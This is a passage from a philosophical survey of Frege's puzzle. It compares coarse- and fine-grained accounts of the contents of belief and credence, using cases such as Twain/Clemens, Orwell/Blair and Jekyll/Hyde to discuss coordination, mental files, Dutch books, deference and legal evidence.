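Another worry is that coarse contents no longer explain much. If we know only that Fred's friend Barney has a belief with the content ⟨Twain, having died⟩, we can't tell whether he will grieve or shrug. Heck replies that no belief leads to action by itself, since what Barney does always depends on what else he believes and wants and, on Heck's view, on how these attitudes are related. The reply is fair, though Heck admits that Frege might still win the argument on this point.

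### Saying which belief someone has gained

If Fred's two beliefs have the same content, we need a way to say which one the grocer gave him. Heck starts from this need in an argument about belief reports in *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* (2014). In Heck's example, Lois Lane is on the phone to Clark Kent, who is about to cover a school board meeting. A colleague tells her that someone has just seen Superman at the meeting, and she hangs up on Clark and rushes out. Heck argues that Lois has gained a new belief, and that ordinary English must have a way to specify it, because people want to explain each other's actions. The only candidate Heck can find is "Lois believes that Superman is at the school board meeting". If Heck is right, the words after "that" can't just specify a coarse content.

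McCullagh replied in *Russellianism unencumbered* (2016) that a better candidate is the report that Lois has a new belief she could express by saying "Superman is at the school board meeting". She can't express her belief about Clark in these words, so this report distinguishes the two beliefs even if reports of the form "Lois believes that ..." don't. Similarly, we can say that the grocer gave Fred a belief that Fred can express by asserting "Sam Clemens has died".

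The proposal is harder to apply when both beliefs involve the same name. Suppose Lois thinks there are two heroes called Superman, one famous for rescuing a cat and the other for rescuing a dog, and believes of each that he can fly. McCullagh suggests she could express one of these beliefs by saying "Superman, who rescued the cat, can fly". The words between the commas tell her listener which hero she means without changing the coarse content of the main claim. But this wouldn't work for Susan, who would say the same things about both of her Bruces.

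McCullagh admits that people seldom report beliefs by quoting whole sentences in this way. They are more likely to quote only the name, as in "Lois believes that 'Superman' is at the meeting." Even if the reply is right about English, it doesn't help the pure account of belief, because on that reply Lois still has two beliefs with the same coarse content.

### Links between thoughts

The philosopher Kit Fine holds that the content of Fred's attitudes includes both their coarse contents and a "coordination scheme", which links occurrences of the same thing when it occurs again *as* the same thing. Clemens occurs in the content of both the belief Fred got from the paper and his belief about his neighbour, but the scheme doesn't link these occurrences. It does link the belief he got from the grocer to his belief about his neighbour.

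Fine explains the links in terms of what he calls semantic requirements. Two of Fred's thoughts may each be required to be about Clemens without being required to be about the same man. This is possible because what follows logically from some requirements need not itself be a requirement.

On this theory, people store contents and links, and they use a link whenever they combine two attitudes in an inference or act on a belief and a desire together. Gray says in *Minimal Fregeanism* that thoughts about the same object contradict each other explicitly only if they are coordinated. So if Fred believes that Twain has died and that Clemens hasn't, his beliefs can't both be true, but he hasn't explicitly contradicted himself.

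Fine counts the links as part of the content of a person's attitudes, taken together, while Heck leaves them out of the content. This makes little difference to Fred's inferences, but it may matter more when several people talk to each other. In *From Coordination to Content*, Cumming (2013) starts from the view that people tell such beliefs apart by their private features, such as mental symbols. Cumming shows how even unsophisticated people could coordinate their symbols with each other's, but argues that wherever they can do this, there is also a relation between their minds that supports a fine-grained content they can share. If that is right, the grocer and Fred might share a content that someone who had only read the obituary would lack, and links between people would count in favour of Frege's view.

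### Mental files

Many philosophers describe coordination in terms of mental files, an idea François Recanati has developed in the most detail. On his theory, a mental file is a representation that holds information about one object. What the file is about depends on how the person gets information from the object, for example by seeing it, and not on whether the information is true. Two files can therefore hold the same information and still be different files. Peter could have two files for Paderewski even if he knew exactly the same things about each supposed Paderewski.

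Fred has one file for his neighbour and another for the author. When he reads the obituary, he adds "has died" to the author's file. When the grocer says "Sam Clemens", Fred adds "has died" to his neighbour's file too. He can combine items in one file without an extra premise. He would contradict himself if he put both "has died" and "has not died" in one file, but he can rationally have one in each.

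Goodman and Gray, in *Mental Filing, Continued…*, argue that this explanation doesn't need files. They imagine two people who believe that the novelist George Eliot was an author and that she came from Nuneaton. The first person would express both beliefs using the name "George Eliot". The second would use "George Eliot" for one and her real name, "Mary Ann Evans", for the other. Only the first person can infer that some author came from Nuneaton. A file theorist explains this by saying that the first person has one file and the second has two. Goodman and Gray say only that the first person's beliefs are coordinated and the second's are not.

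Goodman and Gray keep the process of *filing*, by which people gather and update information about things, but do without the files. A theorist could justify the files by finding a mental process that is sensitive to which file an item is in, but Goodman and Gray find that philosophers who posit files usually avoid committing to any such process. Their objection is convincing when files are meant to explain why Fred's inferences are reasonable. It doesn't rule out that psychologists will find something like files in memory.

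### Fragments of memory

Other philosophers divide the mind into larger pieces. Robert Stalnaker, who takes contents to be sets of possible worlds, holds that a person can have several separate belief states, each guiding their actions in different circumstances. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a fragmented mind by listing the information available to a person for each purpose. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" does. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek relate beliefs to questions, so that what people believe about one question may not be available when they face another.

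On these theories, people store whole bodies of information, called fragments, and a question or task determines which one they consult. A fragment is contradictory if there is no possible world in which everything in it is true. Two fragments can contradict each other even if neither is contradictory by itself, and this causes no problem until a task requires both.

Suppose that Fred has read the obituary but hasn't yet spoken to the grocer. He has one fragment about books and another about his neighbours, and he assumes that Sam is alive. The table shows how he might answer some questions:

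| Question put to Fred | Fragment he consults | His answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has Mark Twain died? | Books | Yes | Yes |
| Has Sam Clemens died? | Neighbours | No | Yes |
| Has the author of *Huckleberry Finn* died? | Books | Yes | Yes |
| Has your eccentric neighbour died? | Neighbours | No | Yes |
| Did Sam Clemens write *Huckleberry Finn*? | Neighbours | Not as far as I know | Yes |
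| Where did Mark Twain live? | Books | I don't know | Next door to Fred |

The first two rows show a difficulty with combining fragments and coarse contents. If we tell questions apart by their possible answers, and the answers are coarse, then "Has Mark Twain died?" and "Has Sam Clemens died?" are the same question. So the question alone can't explain why Fred consults different fragments. The name has to make the difference, as it does for some language models. Elga and Rayo can allow for this by treating the two wordings as different prompts. But we then need to explain why the two names lead Fred to different information, which is much like the original problem.

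Heck raises a more serious difficulty in discussing Soames's suggestion. Fred's beliefs about Twain and Clemens aren't separate in any familiar sense, since he can think about both at once. He might tell his wife, "Twain has died, but at least Sam is well." To say this he needs information from both fragments, but the two pieces of coarse information aren't both true in any possible world. People who can't think of the word "dreamt", by contrast, can't access the information they need until someone mentions the word. Fragmentation therefore seems to explain failures of memory better than it explains Frege cases. A theorist could add that Fred's thoughts of Twain and Clemens are uncoordinated, but this would explain his remark whether or not his memory is fragmented.

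The possible-worlds approach does make clear what Fred would have to do to integrate his fragments. Let *B* be the set of worlds in which everything in his book fragment is true, and *N* the set in which everything in his neighbour fragment is true. If the fragments agreed, he could combine them by moving to *B* ∩ *N*, the set of worlds that belong to both. But the man is dead in every world in *B* and alive in every world in *N*, so *B* ∩ *N* is empty. Fred would need to do several things:

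1. **Discover that Twain is Clemens.** On a coarse-grained account, this gives him no new content, because he already believed that Clemens is Clemens. He gains a link between his thoughts.
2. **Settle the conflict.** He has an obituary as evidence that the man is dead, and had merely assumed that Sam was alive. If he gives up that assumption, *N* expands to a larger set, *N*′, and he can move to *B* ∩ *N*′.
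3. **Use the combined information under either name.** He can then say that Sam wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and that Twain lived next door.
4. **Revise whatever depended on his old answers**, such as a plan to visit Sam on Sunday.

The grocer's news has a much smaller effect. It removes the conflict by changing Fred's answers in the second and fourth rows from no to yes. Fred can then grieve for his neighbour without integrating anything, and he still doesn't know that Sam wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

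### Ravens and radio reports

Almotahari and Gray agree that coordination affects what people do, but argue in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations* that it isn't part of content and doesn't belong in the central laws of psychology. Their view is an improved version of Fodor's. They start from the principle that we should divide contents exactly as finely as psychological explanations require. To decide what these explanations require, they look at how explanation works in biology.

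All else being equal, ravens are black. Albino ravens don't refute this generalization, because their unusual genes interrupt the normal connection between being a raven and being black. Biologists could replace it with a stricter generalization about the genes that produce black feathers, and replace "ravens have two wings" with one about the genes that produce two wings. The new generalizations would have fewer exceptions, but they would hide the connection between these traits, which natural selection has shaped together in ravens. A generalization with exceptions can therefore be a better explanation than a stricter one.

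Almotahari and Gray propose psychological laws of the same kind. One is that, all else being equal, people who want someone to be happy and believe that person is unhappy will try to cheer them up. The law refers only to attitudes and coarse contents. Suppose Frederica wants her neighbour Stefani Germanotta to be happy. She hears on the radio that Lady Gaga is unhappy but does nothing, because she doesn't know that this is Stefani's stage name. Almotahari and Gray compare her to an albino raven. She has the relevant belief and desire, but not in the normal way, because they are uncoordinated.

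Other psychological laws still apply to Frederica, just as an albino raven has two wings for the same reason as any other raven. So she doesn't fall outside psychology, which is what Fodor's critics thought he was saying about people in Frege cases. If she thinks that Stefani is mean-spirited and enjoys hearing about miserable celebrities, she may phone Stefani with the news about Gaga. Her attitudes explain this call just as they would if the unhappy celebrity were Miley Cyrus.

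Almotahari and Gray argue that calling a counterexample abnormal is not special pleading. They consider how people normally acquire a belief and a desire that together give them a reason to act. Frederica cares about Stefani, so she goes next door, talks to her and finds out that she is unhappy. Because she was trying to find out about Stefani, her new belief is coordinated with her desire for Stefani to be happy. When she hears about Gaga on the radio, it is just a coincidence that her belief and desire are about the same person. "Normal" here means the result of a mind working properly, not the most common result. The Harvard Square case is therefore no objection, however many people the observer fails to recognise.

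In *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, Almotahari and Gray argue that fine-grained laws contain too much detail. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at a button when it lights up red. If the light is scarlet, she pecks because it is red, not because it is scarlet, since she would also have pecked at another shade of red. Similarly, suppose Fred wants Clemens to like him, hears that Clemens is vain and writes him a flattering letter. Fred would still have written to him if he had thought of Clemens as Twain in both his belief and his desire.

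This is a good argument that the *particular* way Fred thinks of Clemens doesn't matter, but a less convincing one that he needn't think of him in the *same* way in both his desire and his belief. If he had thought of him as Clemens in his desire and as Twain in his belief, he wouldn't have written the letter. Almotahari and Gray's test concerns only what would have happened in the alternative closest to the actual situation, so they have to assume that Fred's ways of thinking of Clemens would still have matched in that alternative.

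Their view also has to explain changes like Fred's. Suppose Frederica hears about Gaga on Monday and does nothing. On Tuesday she goes next door, sees that Stefani is unhappy and tries to cheer her up. The coarse law seems unable to explain this, because she already had a belief and a desire with the right contents on Monday. Almotahari and Gray answer that her belief and desire explain why she tried to cheer Stefani up, but that we also have to mention coordination to explain why she did so on Tuesday and not on Monday.

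They call the answer about Tuesday a "mixed-level" explanation and compare it to the generalization that albino ravens are white, which explains something but doesn't make albino ravens a species. Similarly, they say, explanations that mention coordination can be perfectly good without showing that coordination is part of content. We can learn how finely to divide contents only from explanations that show how an action made sense given the person's attitudes.

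This distinction is the most doubtful part of their case. They support it by citing philosophers since Frank Ramsey who have connected belief with successful action, but they admit that their assumptions aren't mandatory. We also want to explain why it was *reasonable* for Fred to stay calm when he read the obituary. He had a good reason not to grieve, since as far as he knew, the dead man was a stranger, whereas an albino raven has no reason for being white. That makes explaining his calm look much more like explaining an action than the comparison with ravens suggests. If so, coordination belongs in the laws of psychology, as Heck thinks. Contents could still be coarse, because Heck puts coordination in the laws but not in the contents.

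### Are links enough?

Gray argues that explanations need something besides attitudes and coarse contents, even if they also have to mention coordination. The argument uses a variation on an example from John Perry. A bear attacks Smith while Jones looks on. Both believe that Smith is in danger and want Smith to be safe, and we can suppose that their other relevant attitudes also match in content and coordination. But Smith has a reason to curl into a ball, while Jones has a reason to shout at the bear.

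Gray changes the story to rule out explaining the difference by what Smith and Jones can see or by Smith's fear. In one version, both are blindfolded in the woods, the bear is silent, and a friend tells them that it is about to attack Smith. In another, there is no bear, but Smith is about to step in mud while wearing new boots. Smith has a reason to stop, and Jones has a reason to warn Smith.

Heck suggests that thoughts about oneself may be special because of how they connect to perception and the sense of one's own body. Gray is willing to accept this connection but doesn't think it counts as coordination, which is a relation between two representations of the same thing. If a bodily sensation doesn't represent anything, a thought can't be coordinated with it. Smith's thoughts must therefore have some further feature that Jones's lack, which Gray calls sense.

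Frege's followers usually hold that two thoughts are coordinated if and only if they have the same sense. Gray uses Peter's two sets of beliefs about Paderewski to argue against this. If Peter's beliefs about the musician involved one sense and his beliefs about the statesman another, we should be able to imagine Paul, whose beliefs have the same contents and links but with the two senses swapped. Gray argues that such a swap is incoherent because there is nothing for it to change. Once we know what is in each set of beliefs, we know everything about what Peter has reason to do. His two sets of beliefs are separate because they are uncoordinated, and a difference in sense would not help explain this.

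Gray calls the resulting view minimal Fregeanism. On this view, sense and coordination both affect what it is reasonable for people to do, and neither determines the other. Gray therefore gives up Frege's constraint as a way of finding differences in sense. If Peter rationally believes that Paderewski is a musician and also doubts it, this shows that his thoughts are uncoordinated, not that they differ in sense. Gray welcomes this result because critics have used the constraint to find a counterexample whenever Fregeans have said what senses are.

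Despite its name, minimal Fregeanism is compatible with coarse contents. Gray uses "sense" for any feature of an attitude, beyond what it refers to and what it is coordinated with, that affects what the person has reason to do. Gray leaves open whether this feature is part of the content. A coarse-grained theorist can treat sense as part of how someone takes a content, as Salmon might with BEL. On this version, Smith and Jones believe the same thing about Smith, but Smith's way of believing it gives Smith a reason to curl up.

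## What happens when belief comes in degrees?

Salmon, Heck and Gray treat belief as something a person either has or lacks, but people are also more or less confident of things. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences and measure them from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences have to fit together arithmetically, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong when someone knows one man under two names.

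### One proposition, two numbers

A credence function gives each proposition exactly one number. It is coherent if the numbers obey the rules of probability. For example, if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences. A coherent person's credences in a proposition and in its negation therefore add up to 1.

The student in Toronto who knows Orwell only as the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has read that he was born in India, and has a credence of 0.9 that he was. The student also sees the name Eric Blair in an old list of Eton schoolboys. Assuming that most such boys were born in England, the student has a credence of only 0.2 that Blair was born in India. On the coarse-grained account, both are credences in the same proposition, ⟨Orwell, being born in India⟩. Fitts (2014) points out in *Chalmers on the Objects of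 Credence* that someone in this position has no credence function, because a function can't give two values for one proposition.

Two ways of choosing a single number for the student's credence both have problems. Salmon's definition of belief, on which it is enough to assent to a proposition taken in one way, suggests choosing the highest, so the student's credence that this man was born in India would be 0.9. But the student is also 0.8 confident that Blair was *not* born in India, so the credence in the negation would be 0.8, and the two would add up to 1.7 instead of 1. Averaging gives 0.55 and 0.45, which do add up to 1, but the student wouldn't act on either figure.

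### Two tickets and a sure loss

Philosophers often connect credences with bets. If the student's credence that Orwell was born in India is 0.9, the student considers 0.9 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if he was and nothing if he wasn't. Suppose a bookmaker sells the student this ticket for 0.9 and buys from the student, for 0.2, a ticket that pays 1 if Blair was born in India. The student has now paid out 0.7 more than they received. They lose this 0.7 wherever the man was born, because if he was born in India, the student collects 1 on the Orwell ticket and pays 1 on the Blair ticket, and otherwise neither ticket pays.

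The student doesn't see this coming, because the student allows for six possibilities and one of them is profitable:

| Possibility | Result of the two bets | Student's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Orwell is Blair, and he was born in India | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| Orwell is Blair, and he was not born in India | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| They are two men, both born in India | −0.7 | 0 |
| They are two men, neither born in India | −0.7 | 0 |
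| They are two men, and only Orwell was born in India | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| They are two men, and only Blair was born in India | −1.7 | 0 |

The last column shows one way to divide the student's credence. This division is coherent on a fine-grained account, where "Orwell was born in India" and "Blair was born in India" express different contents. The first, third and fifth rows add up to 0.9, the credence that Orwell was born in India. The first, third and sixth add up to 0.2, the credence that Blair was. The bets also look fair, since a 0.7 chance of winning 0.3 balances a 0.3 chance of losing 0.7.

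Fine contents don't make every set of numbers coherent, however. Let *O* be the proposition that Orwell was born in India, *B* the proposition that Blair was, and *I* the proposition that Orwell is Blair. Then:

1. The credence in *O* is the credence in *O* ∧ *B* plus the credence in *O* ∧ ¬*B*.
2. The credence in *O* ∧ *B* can't be higher than the credence in *B*, which is 0.2.
3. So the credence in *O* ∧ ¬*B* is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.
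4. *I* and *O* ∧ ¬*B* can't both be true, since one man can't both have been born in India and not have been.
5. So the credence in *I* is at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The table shows a student who is at this limit. Now suppose the student's credence that Orwell is Blair is 0.5. The bookmaker can sell the student a third ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if Orwell is Blair. This adds 0.5 to the result in the first two rows and subtracts 0.5 in the other four, so the student loses at least 0.2 in every row.

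### Does the loss show that the student is irrational?

Many philosophers hold that people are irrational if their credences would lead them to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. The student with three tickets fits this description, because a little arithmetic would have revealed the problem. Arithmetic would not help the student with two tickets, who could avoid the loss only by knowing a fact about a pen-name. A bookmaker who knows such a fact can take money from sensible people, just as one who already knows the result of a race can.

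A coarse-grained theorist might reply that the rules of probability describe ideal thinkers. These rules already require certainty about every logical truth, including those too complicated for anyone to prove, so they could also require certainty about every true identity. The philosopher David Chalmers answers this reply in *Probability and Propositions*. Better reasoning would help people who are unsure of a logical truth, but even unlimited reasoning power would not resolve the student's uncertainty about the identity.

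Chalmers also argues that the requirement would make credences pointless. We can name the truth-value of any sentence, such as "It will rain in Toronto tomorrow", without knowing which value it is. If the sentence is true, then a statement identifying the named value with *true* is a true identity. Someone who was certain of all true identities would therefore know whether it will rain, and everything else, and would have no uncertainty left to measure. This reply seems convincing to me. The loss of 0.7 shows that the student lacks information, as Kripke said of Pierre, so it is a mistake to use the loss as a test of incoherence.

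### Jekyll, Hyde and a writer of letters

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011), Chalmers turned such cases into an argument against coarse contents. By "objects of credence" he means the entities to which a successful theory of credence assigns numbers, which are called contents here. He favors Bayesianism, which holds that people have credences and should revise them by conditionalization. When someone learns *E*, their new credence in a hypothesis should equal their previous credence in it on the supposition that *E*.

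*Probability and Propositions*, an earlier version of the paper, applies this rule to Utterson, the lawyer in Robert Louis Stevenson's story about Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Utterson knows that Jekyll has property *P* and that one in ten people with *P* have schizophrenia, so his credence that Jekyll has it is 0.1. He also knows that nine in ten people with both *P* and another property, *Q*, have schizophrenia, so his credence that Jekyll has it, supposing that Jekyll has *Q*, is 0.9. He then sees that Hyde has *Q*. On the coarse-grained account, he has learned that Jekyll has *Q*, so he should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia to 0.9. But it would be absurd for him to do so, because he has no idea that Jekyll is Hyde.

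The other case is real, with simplified numbers. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote witty letters to newspapers in northern California. Many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon. In 1998 Don Foster, a professor of English, compared the letters with the work of Pynchon and of a little-known poet, Tom Hawkins, and found that they were much more like Hawkins's. Suppose Foster began with a credence of 0.5 that Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.5 that she was Pynchon, and thought the similarities 99 per cent likely if she was Hawkins and 1 per cent likely if she wasn't. His new credence should be

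(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

If Tinasky was Hawkins, the coarse-grained account implies that Foster had nothing to find out, even though his reasoning looks exemplary. On that account, the proposition that Tinasky was Hawkins is just the proposition that Hawkins was Hawkins, and Foster was already certain of that.

A coarse-grained theorist can insist that Foster's credence was 1 all along, but then has to explain why the calculation works so well with a starting value of 0.5. The claim that Utterson should update to 0.9 is even harder to defend. Rejecting Bayesianism wouldn't help much, because the argument assumes only that people should become more confident of a hypothesis when they learn something that supports it. Almost every theory of evidence includes some such principle.

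### Braun's reply

Braun (2016), in *The Objects of Belief and Credence*, replies that these are old objections in a new form, and that coarse-grained theorists can adapt their old answers. These theorists already say that a person can believe a proposition when taking it in one way but not when taking it in another, and they can say the same about credence. If *o* is how the student takes the proposition on hearing "Orwell" and *b* is how the student takes it on hearing "Blair", the student's credence is 0.9 relative to *o* and 0.2 relative to *b*.

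We can build this into the theory in two ways. One is to give each person a separate credence function for each way of taking propositions. Chalmers objects that this leaves out how the functions affect each other. People use information about one person to revise their opinions about another, so they need conditional credences that connect propositions taken in different ways. The better option is a single function that assigns a number to each pair of a proposition and a way of taking it. The student's two numbers then belong to different pairs, and Utterson's evidence about Hyde is distinct from the evidence that would have changed his mind about Jekyll.

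Chalmers responds that this concedes the point, because credences that attach to pairs don't attach to coarse contents. In *Referentialism and the Objects of Credence* (2016), he says that by Chalmers's definitions, Braun agrees with him about credence and doesn't hold a coarse-grained view of belief either. But the two use "objects of belief" differently. Chalmers explained in an earlier reply, *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"*, that Braun uses the term for whatever "that" clauses refer to in belief reports, while Chalmers uses it for whatever plays a certain role in a theory of rational thought. Chalmers allows that beliefs may have contents of both kinds.

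Much of this dispute is therefore about words, but Chalmers is right that we can't work out from coarse contents alone how confident the student is, or how the student should respond to evidence. Braun doesn't deny this. The argument refutes only the coarse-grained theorists who hold the pure account, which leaves out ways of taking, and Heck had already refuted them with the case of Fred's grief.

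Chalmers and Braun still disagree about what the ways of taking are. Braun is sympathetic to the view that they are something like sentences in a language of thought. Chalmers wants each one to determine a set of possibilities, so that we can reason about credences by comparing sets. For instance, if every possibility in one set is also in another, the credence in the second must be at least as high as the credence in the first. He uses possibilities that reasoning alone can't rule out, including some in which the writer called "Orwell" and the schoolboy called "Blair" are different people.

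Each of Chalmers's possibilities also has a marked person and time, because people can be unsure who they are. Chalmers imagines Zaphod Beeblebrox, president of the galaxy, who knows every objective fact about a symmetrical universe containing another president exactly like him. Zaphod has pointed to both presidents on a screen and named them Alpha and Beta, but he can still have a credence of 0.5 that he is Alpha. Since he knows every objective fact, his credence must be divided between two possibilities with the same world but a different president marked.

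Chalmers's final proposal pairs each such way of thinking with its coarse content. Braun says this proposal has much the same structure as the coarse-grained theories Chalmers criticises, but is more speculative and dubious.

### Foxes and functions

In *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?*, Fitts (2021) rejects a step that Chalmers needs to get from credence functions to the nature of belief. Fitts objects that a credence function is a model, and we shouldn't confuse a model with what it models. Ecologists use equations in which the number of foxes and rabbits varies continuously, but nobody concludes that there are fractions of foxes. Similarly, a Bayesian may assign numbers to pairs because this makes the model work, without supposing that people believe pairs. People could believe only the proposition, with the other member of the pair recording how they believe it.

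Fitts also says that Bayesianism contributes nothing to the argument. If ways of taking are fine enough to explain how a rational person can believe and disbelieve the same proposition, they are also fine enough to separate the student's credences. If they aren't, the coarse-grained theory already fails for ordinary belief.

The first objection is right that we can't read the contents of beliefs off the inputs to a function. But we can still use a model to learn which distinctions matter. The ecologist's fractions are a mathematical convenience that we could remove by using a more complicated model, whereas we can't model the student's behaviour correctly without distinguishing *o* from *b*. So the student's mind must contain something that corresponds to the distinction, although, as Fitts says, it needn't be part of the content. The second objection seems correct too, except that degrees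 of belief do rule out one coarse-grained strategy, which says that a person has an attitude to a proposition if they have it under *some* way of taking it. That strategy works for belief but not for credence, as the sum of 1.7 shows.

### Deferring to Orwell but not to Blair

Mahtani (2024), in *The objects of credence*, argues that our credences are about things "under designators", that is, under names or descriptions, rather than about things in themselves. In Mahtani's example, Tom can have a high credence that George Orwell is a writer and a low credence that Eric Blair is, though they are the same person. Objective chances do not depend on the designator. If someone draws a name from a hat containing one slip for each guest at a party, then whatever Tom thinks, the chance that Orwell wins is the chance that Blair wins.

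Mahtani is more interested in what follows for people who use credences, such as economists, than in the nature of belief. One consequence concerns deference to experts. To defer to someone about a question is to have a credence of, say, 0.7 on the supposition that theirs is 0.7, and likewise for other values. Philosophers usually treat deference as a relation between two people. But Mahtani points out in *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024) that Tom might defer to George Orwell and not to Eric Blair, if he doesn't know they are the same man. He may completely trust Orwell, who wrote *Homage to Catalonia*, about the Spanish Civil War, but ignore Blair's views on it when they meet in a café.

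This affects the intuitive principle that we should defer to anyone who reasons perfectly and has all our evidence and more. Mahtani tests it with a card game in which Ann, Bob and Carol each get one card. The dealer secretly chooses one player as the "mug", who gets a black card, and another as the "lucky player", who gets a red card. The third player gets a card at random. The players know these rules but not who has which role. Before anyone looks, Ann's credence that there are two red cards is 1/2, because whether there are two depends only on the third player's card.

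Now the players look at their cards. A player is twice as likely to see black if two of the three cards are black as if only one is. So when the mug sees a black card, his or her credence that there are two red cards falls to 1/3. By the same reasoning, the lucky player's rises to 2/3. Ann can work this out before she looks. After looking, each of these players will have all the evidence she has now and more, so the principle requires her to defer to both, which means having a credence of both 1/3 and 2/3 that there are two red cards.

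Mahtani's solution, restated in *Replies to commentators* (2024), is to defer to people only under appropriate designators. A designator is appropriate if the person it picks out wouldn't change their credence in the matter at hand on learning that it applied to them. "The mug" fails this test because players who learned that they were the mug would realise that they had been bound to get a black card, and would go back to 1/2. "Bob" passes because Bob already knows his own name. Ann should therefore defer to Bob, and this causes no conflict because she doesn't know in advance what his credence will be.

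Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, argues that there are simpler repairs. One is to average people's degrees of belief when several of them deserve deference, which gives Ann 1/2 again. Mahtani replies with a variation in which Ann suspects that a good card may make the other players too giddy to think rationally. The mug is then the only player she fully trusts to stay rational, so there is nothing to average, and she would adopt 1/3 under Bovens's rule. The reply is effective, and it shows that the problem is how Ann picks out the mug, not how many people she trusts.

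Mahtani finds a similar problem in welfare economics. Under a standard principle, a policy is better if it improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's. Suppose Ann and Bob can either toss a coin for a prize of 10 or take 4 each. Ann and Bob each expect 5 from the toss, so the principle favours the toss. But "the loser of the toss" can expect nothing, and would be better off with 4. Mahtani's revised principle requires a policy to do well however we refer to the people affected. Bovens objects that this would stop us from using lotteries to distribute things fairly.

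### Building possibilities out of sentences

If credences depend on designators, we need some other account of the propositions to which they attach. List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, shows how to construct them while keeping the ordinary rules of probability. His method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of sentences that includes the negation of each one.
2. Decide which combinations of sentences are "tenable", meaning that the person can't currently rule them out.
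3. Treat each complete tenable combination, which contains either the sentence or its negation in every case, as a possible world.
4. Treat a proposition as a set of these worlds, and assign credences to propositions in the usual way.

In the student's case, "Orwell was born in India", "Blair was born in India" and "Orwell is Blair" can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The student can rule out the two in which "Orwell is Blair" is true but only one of the other sentences is. The remaining six are the rows of the table above. The proposition that Orwell was born in India is the set of worlds in the first, third and fifth rows, and the proposition that Blair was born in India is the set of worlds in the first, third and sixth.

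List's method gives each person their own possibilities. Someone who learns that Orwell is Blair rules out the last four rows, and the two propositions become one. List also suggests that if two people consider the same sentences, we can check whether one person's possibilities include all of the other's, and we can combine their possibilities to model a conversation between them.

Mahtani welcomes the method but asks what rationality still requires if people can decide on a whim which combinations are tenable. List himself wants to call it irrational to have different credences in "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author", but the mathematics allows someone to treat "Orwell is a writer but not an author" as tenable. So the method shows that the student's credences can be coherent. To show that they are reasonable, we need an independent account of what the student ought to be able to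 rule out, which a theory of coordination or of ways of taking could still help provide.

Mahtani also questions List's requirement that every tenable combination be part of a complete tenable one. Someone might accept the axioms of arithmetic and reject a complicated theorem without noticing a problem. But a complete combination would have to take a position on every step of the proof, and then the contradiction might be obvious. This makes it harder to use the method to model ignorance of mathematics. It doesn't affect the student, because even the complete combinations in the table contain no contradiction that reasoning could reveal.

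### How fine-grained is evidence?

Williamson, by contrast, defends a coarse-grained account of the content of evidence, though *The Content of Legal Evidence* (Williamson, 2025) also sets out a serious challenge to it. Mr Hyde is on trial for murder, and nobody in court knows that he is Dr Jekyll. The jury will take notice if a witness testifies that Mr Hyde was at the scene, but will dismiss the testimony as irrelevant if the witness says that Dr Jekyll was there. In some sense they would be right to dismiss it, even though the two statements have the same content on a coarse-grained account.

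Williamson also grants that fine contents would respect the limits of human reasoning, since two statements can be equivalent without anyone being able to tell. But he thinks that other considerations favour coarse contents:

- **Mathematics.** In probability theory, propositions are sets of possibilities, and two sets with the same members are the same set. A theory that separated all the statements people fail to recognise as equivalent might be too weak or too complicated to use.
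- **Different kinds of evidence.** A court has to weigh photographs, memories of a face and sentences in several languages against each other. It can do so only if they all bear on the same propositions.
- **Passing evidence on.** A hostage who thinks "Today I heard voices in the corridor" has to think "*Yesterday* I heard voices" to keep the same evidence the next day. "Today" and "yesterday" present the day in different ways, and what the hostage needs to preserve is the day itself.
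- **Publicity.** A court's evidence has to be available to everyone involved, however each of them thinks of the defendant.

He adds that there may be no natural limit to how finely we divide contents. A speaker who isn't quite sure that furze is gorse may treat "Mary saw no furze on that hill" as slightly better evidence than "Mary saw no gorse on that hill" that there is no furze there. If this shows that the two words have different senses, then senses are divided as finely as words, and we might as well talk about the words instead.

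Williamson's view implies that people can be badly wrong about their own credences. Jurors asked how confident they are that Hyde did it, supposing that Jekyll did, will give a number near 0. On Williamson's view the right answer is 1, because they are supposing the very proposition they are asked about. Betting wouldn't reveal this credence either, since someone has to offer the bets in words. Williamson accepts this implication. He has long argued that people can't always know what their evidence is, and so can't always know whether they are following norms that require them to respect it. He thinks his view seems wrong because we rely on a rule of thumb, judging what people's evidence supports by imagining how they would respond to a sentence. This usually works, but it fails when two sentences express the same proposition.

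This is plausible for evidence but much less so for credence. Whether a fingerprint supports the claim that a certain man is guilty can depend on facts that the jury doesn't know. But credences are supposed to be states of the jurors' minds, and everything the jurors say and do fits a conditional credence near 0. If their real conditional credence is 1, it explains nothing about them. A theorist could therefore use coarse contents to describe what the evidence supports and still need ways of taking those contents to describe how confident people are.

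Williamson accepts that, to understand the jury's thinking, we can model "Jekyll" and "Hyde" as names that may stand for different men in different possibilities, as in the student's table. He considers this useful in particular cases but opposes turning it into a general theory of evidence. Chalmers and List would do the same calculation and say that it describes the contents of the jurors' credences.

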